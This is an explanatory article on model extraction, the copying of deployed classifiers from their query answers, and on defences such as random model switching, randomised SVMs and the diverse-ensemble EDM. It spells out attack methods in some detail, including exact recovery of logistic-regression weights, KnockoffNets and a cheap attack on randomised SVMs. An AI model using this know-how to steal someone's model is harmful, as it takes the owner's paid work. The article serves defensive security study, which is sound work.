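# Can ensembles and noisy outputs stop a classifier from being copied?

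## How can a classifier be copied from its answers alone?

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its answers, without access to its inner workings. It is also called model stealing and, in older work, reverse engineering. The deployed model is the target model, and the copy that the attacker trains is the clone. A common target is a classifier, which assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph as one of 200 species of bird. Companies sell access to such models over the internet, usually charging per query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that this arrangement both protects and exposes a model. Customers never see its design or its weights (the numbers inside it that training adjusts),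 but anyone who pays can collect its answers.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons for wanting a clone. A customer who has one no longer pays for queries. A clone can leak facts about the private data used to train the target model. And someone who wants to get spam or malware past a filter can study a clone of it at leisure. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still treats extraction as a basic class of attack on machine learning, in part because a clone makes other attacks easier.

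Research on this question began with spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter, and they asked how an attacker could acquire that knowledge. Their attacker had to learn only enough to get a message through, which takes less knowledge than a full copy. They gave efficient algorithms for doing this with linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input and compare the sum with a threshold. Most of the research on copying dates from 2016 or later, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences.

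### What an answer contains

A classifier with $K$ classes typically computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into confidence scores with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

The scores are positive and sum to 1. Some services return every score, and some return only the top few. Others offer label-only access, which means they return only the name of the most likely class.

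Scores give an attacker more information than labels do. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "wolf", one with scores of 0.98 for wolf and 0.02 for husky, the other with 0.51 and 0.49. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the second photograph is almost on the boundary between the classes and the first is far from it. An attacker who sees only the labels gets the same answer for both, and would have to change each photograph step by step and keep querying until the label flipped to find this out.

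For the simplest classifiers, exact scores give away everything. Logistic regression, a standard two-class model, takes an input of $d$ numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta)}}.$$

The attacker does not know the $d$ weights or the constant, which makes $d+1$ unknowns. But anyone can undo the squeezing:

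$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta.$$

The attacker chose $x$ and read $p$ from the answer, so this is a linear equation in the unknowns. Each query gives one such equation, and $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for the unknowns as long as no equation follows from the others.

When $d=2$, an attacker can recover the whole model with three queries. Suppose the input (0, 0) returns 0.6225. Its log-odds are $\ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5$, so $\beta = 0.5$. The input (1, 0) returns 0.9241, whose log-odds are 2.5, so $w_1 = 2.5 - 0.5 = 2$. The input (0, 1) returns 0.3775, whose log-odds are −0.5, so $w_2 = -0.5 - 0.5 = -1$.

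Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions trained on a range of public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices of the time, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on $d$ and not on the amount of training data. The attack also depends on precise scores, because rounding them makes the equations inexact. With labels alone, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on the same models.

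Solving the equations algebraically does not work for neural networks, because their equations are not linear and have no neat solution. The same researchers attacked a small network with 2,225 unknowns by searching for a solution numerically. They adjusted the weights of a copy until its scores matched the ones they had collected, which is the same as training a clone. The search can settle on a wrong answer, but more data makes that less likely. With 2,225 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and with 11,125 it agreed on 99.96%.

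### The basic attack

The general attack has three steps. The attacker chooses a set of inputs, sends them to the target model and stores the answers, then trains a clone on the stored pairs as if the answers were correct. For each query, training usually tries to make the following quantity (the cross-entropy) small:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \hat{y}_k,$$

where $y_k$ is the target's score for class $k$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the clone's. It is smallest when the two lists are the same. Under label-only access, $y$ is 1 for the returned class and 0 for all others. A defence that changes the scores changes $y$, and so pulls the clone towards the wrong list.

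The attacker doesn't need to know the target model's design or training data, though "from its answers alone" is a slight overstatement. In image experiments, the clone often starts as a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Such a network can already distinguish visual features such as fur and feathers, and the target's answers train it to sort images into the target's classes.

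### Where the queries come from

An attacker seldom has the target's training data, and the choice of a substitute decides how many queries the attack takes.

**Natural images from another dataset.** Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, showed that the images need not have much to do with the task. They trained four target models and sent each of them 60,000 images, picked at random from ImageNet or from OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. Their attack, KnockoffNets, gave these results:

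| Task of the target model | Accuracy of target | Clone, ImageNet queries | Clone, OpenImages queries | Target's classes also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 73.6% | 42% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 1% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% | 15% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% | 0% |

The bird clone had seen almost none of the 200 species during the attack, yet it named two thirds of the test birds correctly. This is probably because a bird classifier returns 200 scores even for a photograph of a car, and those scores depend on the same colours, shapes and textures that it uses for birds. The eye-disease clone reached 82% of its target's accuracy, but that result is weaker than it looks because guessing among five equally common grades is right 20% of the time. Counting only accuracy above that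 20%, the clone reached about 73% of the target's level.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried a version that learns during the attack which kinds of image to send. When the pool of images included the target's own training data, this version matched the random method's bird result with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000. Without that data, it helped much less. They then used 30 dollars' worth of queries to copy a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, and the clones reached 76 to 82% of the service's performance. The test labels were the service's own answers, screened by hand, so these percentages measure agreement with the service more than correctness.

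*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) notes that KnockoffNets assumes the service returns a full list of scores for every query. The attack remains a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks. Most KnockoffNets queries are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the target model's training data. Several defences try to exploit this by treating unfamiliar inputs differently, which helps less against an attacker who has realistic data.

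An attacker with only a few real examples can query the target on variants of them. In Jacobian-based data augmentation (JBDA), the attacker first queries the target on the real examples and trains a rough clone on the answers. The attacker then computes the clone's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that shows how each of the clone's scores would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker uses it to shift every image in the direction that most affects the score of its current class, queries the target on the altered images, retrains the clone on the enlarged set, and repeats.

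The method traces the target's boundaries near the seed images and explores little else. According to *D-ADD* (2025), clones made this way are much less accurate than those from other attacks, because they are usually meant to help craft adversarial examples (inputs with small changes, chosen to make a model err). *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that JBDA has succeeded only on small datasets. Still, a rough clone can be enough to craft adversarial examples. In an early attack of this type, described by Tramèr and colleagues, the attackers accepted about 80% agreement between the clone and the target, and the adversarial examples they built on the clone still fooled the target with high probability.

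**Images from a generator.** In data-free extraction, the attacker has no real images. A second network, the generator, turns random numbers into synthetic images, which the attacker sends to the target model. In one common design, the attacker trains the clone to agree with the target on these images and trains the generator to produce images on which the clone and target disagree. As training continues, the queries shift toward images the clone still gets wrong.

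Attacks that train a generator need many queries. The generator produces noise at first, and because the attacker cannot compute the target's derivatives, the best-known versions use extra queries to estimate them. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* says these attacks need millions of queries, compared with thousands for KnockoffNets. Image services charged one or two dollars per 1,000 queries when Orekondy and colleagues wrote. At that rate, the 60,000 queries behind the table above would cost 60 to 120 dollars, and every million would cost 1,000 to 2,000 dollars.

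### Accuracy, fidelity and exact weights

The attacker's purpose determines what counts as a good clone. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) set out the distinctions that most later work uses.

Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service cares about *clone accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the clone classifies correctly. Someone who wants to fool the original model, called the target, cares about *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the clone and the target give the same label, even if it is wrong. If the target is right on 90 of 100 inputs, a clone that is also right on 90 but wrong on ten different ones has the same accuracy but a fidelity of only 80%, because they disagree on 20 inputs. To reach perfect fidelity, the clone would have to copy all ten of the target's mistakes.

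The most demanding goal is to recover the original's exact weights. Nobody can do this from a neural network's answers alone, because many sets of weights produce identical behaviour. In a network built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling everything that goes into a unit and halving everything that comes out changes no answer. Reordering the units doesn't either. A realistic goal is a network that gives the same output as the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for networks with a single hidden layer. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease reveals the weights of one unit. To locate the creases, they needed the raw logits at full 64-bit precision.

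Training a clone does not reproduce the target exactly, however many answers the attacker collects. In another of their experiments, on small pictures of clothing, the attacker had the target's own training images and knew how the target had been trained. The clones still agreed with the target on only 93.4% of test images, 67% of adversarial examples and 60% of random noise inputs. The gap comes from randomness in training, which makes two runs on the same data produce different networks. If clones of a defended model reach only 93% fidelity, the defence may therefore have had no effect, and the figure is hard to interpret without the fidelity of clones of the same model undefended.

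A defence can thus block one goal and leave another open. Rounding removes the fine digits that reveal a crease, but when Orekondy and colleagues rounded the scores to two decimals, the clones kept 99% of their usual accuracy. Another defence might lower a clone's accuracy by 15 points, leaving it too inaccurate to compete commercially but good enough for someone who only wants to get past a filter.

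### Defences, and what it means for copying to fail

One family of defences uses an *ensemble*, several models trained for the same task, instead of a single model. The service may average their answers or pick one of the models for each query. Tramèr and colleagues suspected in 2016 that ensembles would resist extraction better, since an attacker might get only a coarse approximation of the combined model, but they did not test the idea. A second family uses *output perturbation*, in which the service changes the scores or labels before returning them. It may add noise, calculate the distortion that will do the most harm to a clone, or make the answers coarser. In the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, the two most common kinds of defence are output perturbation and monitoring queries for signs of an attack.

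Altering the scores also makes them worse for honest customers. The usual measure of the damage is *L1 distortion*, the sum of the absolute changes to the scores. If the service turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the distortion is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. The maximum is 2, when the service moves all the probability from one class to another. Changing the top label takes a distortion of at least the gap between the two highest scores, which is 0.5 here. A service can therefore distort a confident answer much more than a doubtful one without changing the top label.

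The attacker's *query budget*, the number of inputs they can send, and their other resources matter as much as the defence. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 95.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With 250 queries and ordinary training, the clone was 53% accurate. When the attacker also trained it on the rest of the target's training images, without using their labels or querying the target on them, accuracy rose to 88%. With 4,000 queries, accuracy was 87% without the extra images and 93% with them. Few attackers would have those particular images, but the comparison shows that a defence tested against a poorly equipped attacker may look stronger than it is.

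A defence may also look stronger when the attacker does not know about it. An *adaptive attacker* knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it, for example through *score recovery*, which means estimating the original scores from the altered ones before training the clone. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that many published defences can be fooled or work only under particular conditions, so a result against an attacker who trains on the answers as given is best read as an upper limit on the protection.

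An attempt to copy a classifier can fail in three senses. In the strictest sense, the clone does no better than guessing. In a weaker sense, which most experiments measure, the clone works but is clearly worse than one trained on unaltered answers with the same budget. The attempt can also fail when the clone works well, if the attacker could have trained an equally good model for less.

That last standard can be surprisingly easy to meet. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker access to an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion private photographs, and compared clones with models trained on ImageNet's public labels. They counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the five highest scores. For the larger of two clone designs, using the target's answers instead of the public labels raised accuracy from 83.5 to 84.8% with about 130,000 images, and from 93.7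 to 94.3% with 1.3 million. If a defence lowered the clone's accuracy by about a point, an attacker who already had those labels would gain nothing from copying. But labels for eye-disease scans take a doctor's time to produce, and an attacker without them might accept a much worse clone.

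## Does switching at random among several models stop the copying?

An ensemble that picks one of its models at random for each query gives the attacker a mixture of answers that no single model fits. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) describes an early trial of this idea on 2,000 emails. The researchers drew two random sets of ten from 20 email features, trained a spam classifier on each set and switched between the two at random. They found the results encouraging, but they tested how well the classifiers handled altered spam and did not measure how easily the classifiers could be copied.

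Vorobeychik and Li (2014) developed a general theory of random switching in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They studied how closely a clone can match a two-class classifier when the attacker sees only labels but can make unlimited queries.

### One fixed classifier

The first result is that when a service always uses the same classifier, an attacker can learn it efficiently from the service's answers if the defender could learn it efficiently.

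A class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, is efficiently learnable if some algorithm can, with high probability and whatever the data, get within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier in the class. The number of examples and the computing time it needs may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$.

In the proof, the defender runs such an algorithm on correctly labelled examples and deploys the result. The attacker gathers inputs of the same kind, labels them with the target's answers and runs the same algorithm. The target is itself in the class and fits the attacker's data perfectly, so the best achievable error is zero. The algorithm gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so the clone disagrees with the target on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The attacker's task is in one respect easier than the defender's, because the target's answers always follow a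 rule in the class exactly, while the correct labels for real emails may not.

The result assumes that the attacker knows the class of models and can draw inputs from the same source as the defender. It also requires a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to work, and nobody has one for deep networks in general. Training them usually works, but Jagielski and colleagues showed experimentally that two runs produce different models. For deep networks, the theorem therefore gives reason to expect good copies but doesn't guarantee near-perfect ones.

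It also applies to ensembles that combine their members' answers. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles such as random forests, which merge the predictions of many decision trees into one, would resist extraction but might still be open to evasion, meaning inputs crafted to get past them. Such an ensemble always gives the same answer to the same input, so the attacker faces a single, more complicated classifier. If the defender's method of building it is efficient in the sense above, the attacker can use that method too. A coarse copy would then come from too few queries or too simple a clone, and a determined attacker can fix both.

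### What switching adds

Random switching is different because the answers no longer follow one rule. Suppose the service has $n$ models and draws model $i$ with probability $p_i$, afresh for each query. Let $D_{ij}$ be the share of inputs on which models $i$ and $j$ give different labels. Count the attacker's error as the chance that the clone's label for a random input differs from the label the service returns. Vorobeychik and Li proved that, with enough answers, the attacker can get this error down to at most

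$$\min_i \sum_{j\neq i} p_j D_{ij}.$$

Suppose the clone is an exact copy of model $i$. It agrees with the service whenever the service draws model $i$. When the service draws another model $j$, which happens with probability $p_j$, the clone disagrees with it on a share $D_{ij}$ of inputs. The overall disagreement rate is therefore $\sum_{j \neq i} p_j D_{ij}$, and the attacker can choose to copy the model that makes this sum smallest.

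With two models, the formula becomes $D\cdot\min(p,\,1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing the first. No attacker can do better, because a clone can match both models where they agree but only one where they disagree. In those cases, its best choice is the label from the model that the service uses more often.

For example, a service might switch at random between two models that disagree on 4% of inputs, using each half the time. Out of 1,000 inputs, the models give the same label on 960 and different labels on 40. A copy of the first model matches the service on the 960 and on about 20 of the other 40, so its error is 2% (98% fidelity). If the service used the first model 90% of the time, the error would fall to 0.4%.

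The 2% disagreement between the clone and the service does the attacker little harm, because the service disagrees with itself just as often. When the same input is sent twice, the service uses two different models half the time, and those models disagree on 4% of inputs, so the two answers differ 2% of the time. Switching lowers the clone's fidelity but not its accuracy, since the clone is identical to one of the defender's own models. If each model is wrong on 3% of inputs, the clone is too, and so is the service on average.

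The defender cannot make the attacker's error large without using bad models. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so $D_{ij}$ is at most the sum of their error rates. The attacker's error is therefore at most twice the largest error rate among the models. For two models used equally often, the limit is tighter, because $D/2$ is at most the average of the two error rates. If such a service is wrong on 1% of inputs, the attacker's error from the switching is at most 1%.

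Adding models does not necessarily help. Vorobeychik and Li note that their exact result fails for three or more models, and a small example shows how an attacker can then do better than the formula predicts. Suppose a service switches at random among three models, using each a third of the time. Each model mislabels 3 of 100 inputs, and no two mislabel the same input. Any two models disagree on 6 inputs, and the service uses a model other than the copied one two-thirds of the time, so a copy of one model differs from the service 4% of the time. A clone that returned the majority label would differ only on the 9 inputs where one model dissents, and only when the service used that model, so it would differ 3% of the time. It would also be more accurate than the service, because the majority is right on all 100 inputs. Ordinary training pushes a clone towards the majority label, provided the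 clone is flexible enough to represent it.

An attacker can also find the models' majority answer by repeating each query. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence that always gives the same answer to the same input, treats this as a weakness of any scheme that makes a new random choice for each query. A service could avoid it by tying the choice of model to the input. The theoretical limit on the attacker's error would still apply, because it requires only one answer per input.

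### Recovering every model

The attacker in this theory fits a single clone. In *Recovery of sparse linear classifiers from mixture of responses*, Gandikota, Mazumdar and Pal (2020) asked when someone could recover all the models behind such a service. They studied linear classifiers that each use only a few of the available features, where the service picks a classifier uniformly at random and returns only a label.

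If the models disagree on a query, an attacker who repeats it will eventually see both labels, but won't know which model gave which. For example, if two different queries each return both plus and minus, the attacker cannot tell whether the two plus answers came from the same model.

Gandikota and colleagues solved this for models that each use at least one feature no other model uses. Their method first works out which features each model uses. It then builds queries around the unshared features, so the attacker can sort the answers by model and estimate each model's weights separately. With $\ell$ models that use $k$ features each, out of $n$ in total, the first step takes on the order of $\ell^6k^3\log^2 n$ queries. The second takes roughly $\ell^3k/\varepsilon$ more, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in the weights.

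Because of the sixth power, going from two models to ten multiplies the first figure by 15,625. The first figure is an upper limit, though, and a cleverer method might need far fewer queries. The attacker must also be free to send any list of numbers as an input, which an email filter may not allow. Still, the condition about unshared features is easy to meet by accident, because a defender who splits the features into separate sets, one per model, always satisfies it.

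### Experiments on spam

Vorobeychik and Li tested their theory on emails from the energy company Enron, using two standard classification methods. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In each experiment, the attacker collected the target's labels and trained a clone on them with the same method the defender had used.

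With a single target model, the results broadly followed the theory, and the SVM was easier to copy than naive Bayes. The researchers attributed this to the SVM being the better learning method, which helps the attacker as much as the defender.

In the switching experiments, the defender split the features into two sets with no overlap, trained a classifier on each and used both equally often. This made the clones noticeably less faithful when the defender had trained on few emails, but the advantage faded as the training set grew. Classifiers trained on little data make many mistakes, and different ones, so they often disagree. With more data, both become more accurate and agree more often, so $D$ shrinks. Switching therefore helps companies with plenty of data and good models the least, even though they have the most to lose from copying.

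There is little evidence from this period on larger ensembles. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, point out that the experiments on switching had used only two separately trained classifiers, and that the researchers had not discussed how to obtain many accurate ones. They also describe an older spam filter that chose at random among 100 ways of weighting its component classifiers. The filter was harder to evade, but that experiment, too, tested evasion rather than copying.

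### When to switch evenly and when not at all

Vorobeychik and Li found that a defender with two unequal models should usually either use both equally or use only the better one, rather than use the better one most of the time and the worse one occasionally.

Let $p$ now be the probability of using the worse model, with error rate $\varepsilon_1$, and let $\varepsilon_2$ be the error rate of the better one. Suppose that the defender gives weight $\beta$ to the attacker's error and $1-\beta$ to the service's own, and wants to maximise

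$$\beta\,D\min(p,\,1-p)-(1-\beta)\bigl(p\,\varepsilon_1+(1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\bigr).$$

Between $p=0$ and $p=\tfrac12$ this is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. Beyond $\tfrac12$ the attacker's error falls but the service's own error does not, so going further never helps the defender. The defender should switch evenly if $\beta D > (1-\beta)(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$ and use only the better model if the inequality is reversed. With $D=4\%$ and error rates of 3% and 2%, switching evenly is better once $\beta$ exceeds 0.2, although it raises the service's average error from 2% to 2.5%.

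This calculation counts every mismatch between clone and service as a gain for the defender, even when it doesn't hinder the attacker. The researchers therefore also modelled what an attacker might do with the clone.

In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input to get past the model they have copied. The input succeeds if the service draws that model. If the service draws the other one, the input succeeds only where the two agree, which has probability $1-D$. The defender does best by switching evenly, whatever the two error rates, which leaves the attacker with a success rate of $1-D/2$. For the models that disagree on 4% of inputs, that is 98%. Because accurate models disagree less, the success rate rises as the defender's models improve. A sender whose message was blocked could also resend it and hope for the other model. An input that fools both models succeeds every time.

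In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tampers with a broad range of inputs. If the tampering spoils 30% of the correct answers, whichever model the service uses, a model that was wrong on 2% of inputs becomes wrong on 31.4%, and one that was wrong on 3% becomes wrong on 32.1%. Mixing in the worse model only adds errors, so the defender should use the better one alone. Using the worse model half the time may be worthwhile if tampering aimed at it does much less damage, because this draws the attacker towards the less damaging target. Switching is also somewhat easier to justify if the attacker can concentrate on inputs that the service classifies correctly, but even then the better model alone is usually the right choice.

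Vorobeychik and Li place ordinary spam closer to the indiscriminate end and spear phishing (messages tailored to a particular victim) closer to the targeted end. Neither attacker model covers someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service, and who would succeed by exactly copying one of the defender's two models.

### A new classifier for every query

A service can also draw models from an unlimited supply instead of switching among a few. *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) does this for linear SVMs, whose label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The method learns a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over lists of weights, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ describes how widely the weights vary and in which directions. For every query $x$, the service draws new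 weights $w$ and returns the sign of $w\cdot x$.

The method chooses the distribution by solving an optimisation problem that makes the weights vary as much as possible while keeping the classifiers drawn from it accurate. The problem is convex, so it has no false optima where a search could get stuck, and standard solvers handle it efficiently.

The randomness falls mostly on doubtful inputs. For a given $x$, the total $w\cdot x$ has mean $\mu\cdot x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}$. The label therefore differs from that of the average classifier with probability

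$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu\cdot x|}{\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An input whose mean total is two standard deviations from zero gets the other label 2.3% of the time. An input exactly on the average boundary gets either label with equal probability. Customers with clear-cut inputs notice almost nothing, while an attacker who probes the boundary gets nearly random answers.

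*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) reports a test of this against an attacker who used active learning, which picks each new query based on earlier answers. The service answered in one of three ways: with new weights for each query, with fixed weights, or with fixed weights and random noise added to the total. On 15 public datasets, the attacker's estimate of the weights was typically about ten times further from the truth when the weights changed with each query than under the other two methods.

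A copy with the wrong weights can still be a good classifier. If few real inputs lie near the boundary, the attacker can get the boundary's angle wrong and still label almost everything correctly. The main objection in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, is that the experiments do not show that the attacker fails to learn a good classifier. Because the random classifiers stay accurate, most of the labels that the attacker collects are right. In the experiments, the defence also reduced how often inputs crafted with the help of the copy got past the target, but on some datasets only from about 80% to 65%.

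When the 2018 study then attacked the defence, two efficient active-learning methods failed because they concentrate their queries close to the boundary. Answers there differed from the reference classifier's about half the time, so even a majority vote over repeated queries gave almost no information.

A much simpler method worked. The attacker sends points spread evenly in all directions from the origin, multiplies each point by its label (+1 or −1) and averages the results. The parts unrelated to the classifier cancel out, so the average points in the direction of its weights. With the estimated and true weights both scaled to length 1, getting within a distance of 0.1 took no more than 10,000 queries, and getting within 0.001 took about 10 million. At the study's assumed price of $0.0001 per query, those attacks cost about $1 and $1,000.

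How much this protects the classifier depends on what the attacker wants. Without the defence, 900 queries costing nine cents recovered a classifier with 64 features to within 0.0001, so the defence makes precise recovery of the weights far more expensive. But at a distance of 0.1, the boundaries of the clone and the average classifier are just under 6 degrees apart, so the two would give the same label to about 97% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. That one-dollar clone may be enough for an attacker who only needs a working copy. A service that monitors its queries might notice the attack, since random points look nothing like a customer's data.

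Chen, Wang and Zhang (2018) extended the randomised SVM in *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty*. They too learned a distribution over classifiers, and reported that it resisted attacks better while keeping accuracy high, especially where no boundary separates the classes cleanly. The attackers in their study alter inputs to evade the classifier, so the results do not show whether the scheme stops copying.

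The limit that Vorobeychik and Li found assumes that the attacker's queries come from the same source as the customers' inputs, on which accurate models rarely disagree. Many attackers don't have such realistic data and have to send something else, such as the miscellaneous photographs of KnockoffNets. Accuracy on customers' inputs does not limit how much the models disagree on these other queries, so a defender could train an ensemble to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

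## Do ensembles built to resist copying do better?

Switching among ordinary models gives little protection because good models give nearly the same answers. *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) describes a defence, the Ensemble of Diverse Models (EDM), that still switches among models but trains them to disagree on unfamiliar images. EDM lowered the accuracy of KnockoffNets clones by 12 to 40 percentage points on five image tasks. It was much less effective against attackers whose queries resembled the target's training data.

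### Five models that agree only on familiar images

The defender trains five neural networks together on two sets of images. The first is the labelled training data, which every network learns to classify correctly. The second contains unlabelled images from another source, which stand in for an attacker's queries, and the training penalises the networks for giving similar answers to them. For CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, the researchers took the second set from Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs.

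The penalty is based on cosine similarity, which compares two lists of scores by treating them as arrows and measuring the angle between them. It is 1 when the lists are the same and 0 when no class gets a positive probability in both. If the classes are cat, dog and ship, the answers (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have a similarity of 0.99, and (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of 0.01.

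Five networks form ten pairs, and the defender wants even the most similar pair to differ. A maximum is awkward to optimise, so the training uses a smooth substitute:

$$\text{diversity loss} = \log\sum_{a<b} e^{\cos(\tilde y_a,\,\tilde y_b)},$$

where $\tilde y_a$ is network $a$'s list of scores for an unfamiliar image. The full training loss is the networks' average cross-entropy on the labelled data plus a constant times the diversity loss.

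Accuracy and disagreement conflict little as aims, since networks that are accurate on real inputs can still disagree on other inputs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.83% to 94.35%, and on the other four tasks it changed by less than 0.1 points. The networks also disagreed on the images the attacker sent, even though these differed from the defender's stand-in images.

The method suits tasks with many classes, where the models can all disagree with one another. A spam filter has only two classes, so at least three of the five models must give any email the same label. Switching between models could still make the answers inconsistent.

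### A secret rule for choosing the model

EDM picks a model using a hash function, a rule that turns each input into a code, and the code determines which model answers. Because the choice isn't random, the same image always goes to the same model, and an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query.

Kariyappa and colleagues chose which model answers by using a small neural network trained on an unrelated ten-class task, which the defender keeps secret. For the CIFAR classifiers, the secret task was reading house numbers. Shown a photograph of a truck, the network still returns a meaningless digit, which usually stays the same if someone rotates the photograph slightly or makes it brighter. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel would change the whole code, so an attacker could collect answers from all five models by submitting several almost identical copies of an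 image. The defender splits each digit into two codes according to the network's confidence, which gives 20 codes, and assigns them to the five models in turn.

This should make a clone less accurate. Suppose an attacker tries to copy an animal classifier by sending it photographs of cars. A single network tends to give similar scores to similar cars, because it responds to the same shapes and colours in each. A clone that learns to reproduce those scores picks up features that also help it recognise animals. EDM, however, may send one red car to a model that labels it a frog and another to a model that labels it a horse. No simple rule fits both answers, so the clone must either produce scores somewhere between the two or memorise individual images, and neither helps it much in recognising animals.

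The hash makes the answers most inconsistent when it sends similar images to different models, but it must also keep sending an image to the same model after small alterations. A hash that protects better against altered copies therefore divides the attacker's data less finely.

### What EDM did to the clones

Kariyappa and colleagues gave the attacker 50,000 queries and full confidence scores. The table shows the accuracy of KnockoffNets clones. The ordinary ensemble has as many models as EDM but is trained without a diversity loss. The last column shows results for an adaptive attacker.

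| Task | Undefended | Ordinary ensemble | EDM | EDM, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.18% | 88.04% | 51.34% | 72.00% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 34.76% | 30.11% | 15.28% | 15.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 84.25% | 68.50% | 63.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 50.44% | 41.16% | 50.98% |
| 17 flower species (Flowers-17) | 69.85% | 54.78% | 30.15% | 54.78% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ensemble lowered clone accuracy by about one point and EDM lowered it by 17, so nearly all the protection came from the trained disagreement. The flower results are less clear because the ordinary ensemble accounted for 15 of the 40 points. The dataset also has only 1,360 images, so the test set is small and the percentages are imprecise.

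All of the EDM clones are more accurate than guessing. The CIFAR-10 clone is right more than two thirds of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so it might still be useful for crafting adversarial examples.

EDM also works when the service returns only labels, because its models disagree about the labels as well as the scores. In that setting, clone accuracy fell from 73.64% to 54.98% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.25% to 28.68% on the flowers, but only from 28.50% to 24.69% on CIFAR-100. A larger clone made little difference on the CIFAR tasks, reaching 67.52% on CIFAR-10 and 43.45% on CIFAR-100. Doubling the query budget to 100,000 also barely helped the attackers, but they ran out of new images before they ran out of queries, so this result is weak evidence about more determined attackers.

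### The attacker's choice of images

EDM did much less against JBDA, the attack that starts from a few real examples and sends altered versions of them. On the clothing task, JBDA clones were 73.28% accurate without the defence and 72.34% accurate with it. On CIFAR-10 they were about 22% accurate either way, but this isn't evidence against EDM because the attack failed even without it. MNIST was the main exception, with a drop from 88.48% to 79.04%. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that altered versions of real images may be too similar to the training images to make the five models disagree.

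Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, tested EDM again while developing a rival defence and found that EDM's effect depended heavily on the attacker's images. When they queried an MNIST digit classifier with handwritten letters, instead of the pictures of clothing used in the original test, the clone's accuracy was 99.39% without EDM and 98.90% with it. The most likely explanation for this small effect is that letters look enough like digits for the five models to agree, although the target networks also differed between the two studies. When they queried a clothing classifier with handwritten characters, which were less like its training images, EDM reduced the clones' accuracy from 71.58% to 21.42%.

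Guo and colleagues found that EDM lowered clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.55% to 72.30%, less than half the 17-point drop originally reported. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 7 points instead of 12. They were proposing a rival defence, so they had some reason to want EDM to look weak, but they used its official code. The comparison in *D-ADD* adds little evidence, because its figures for undefended clones come from new experiments, while its EDM figures match the 2021 results to the second decimal and are probably copied from them.

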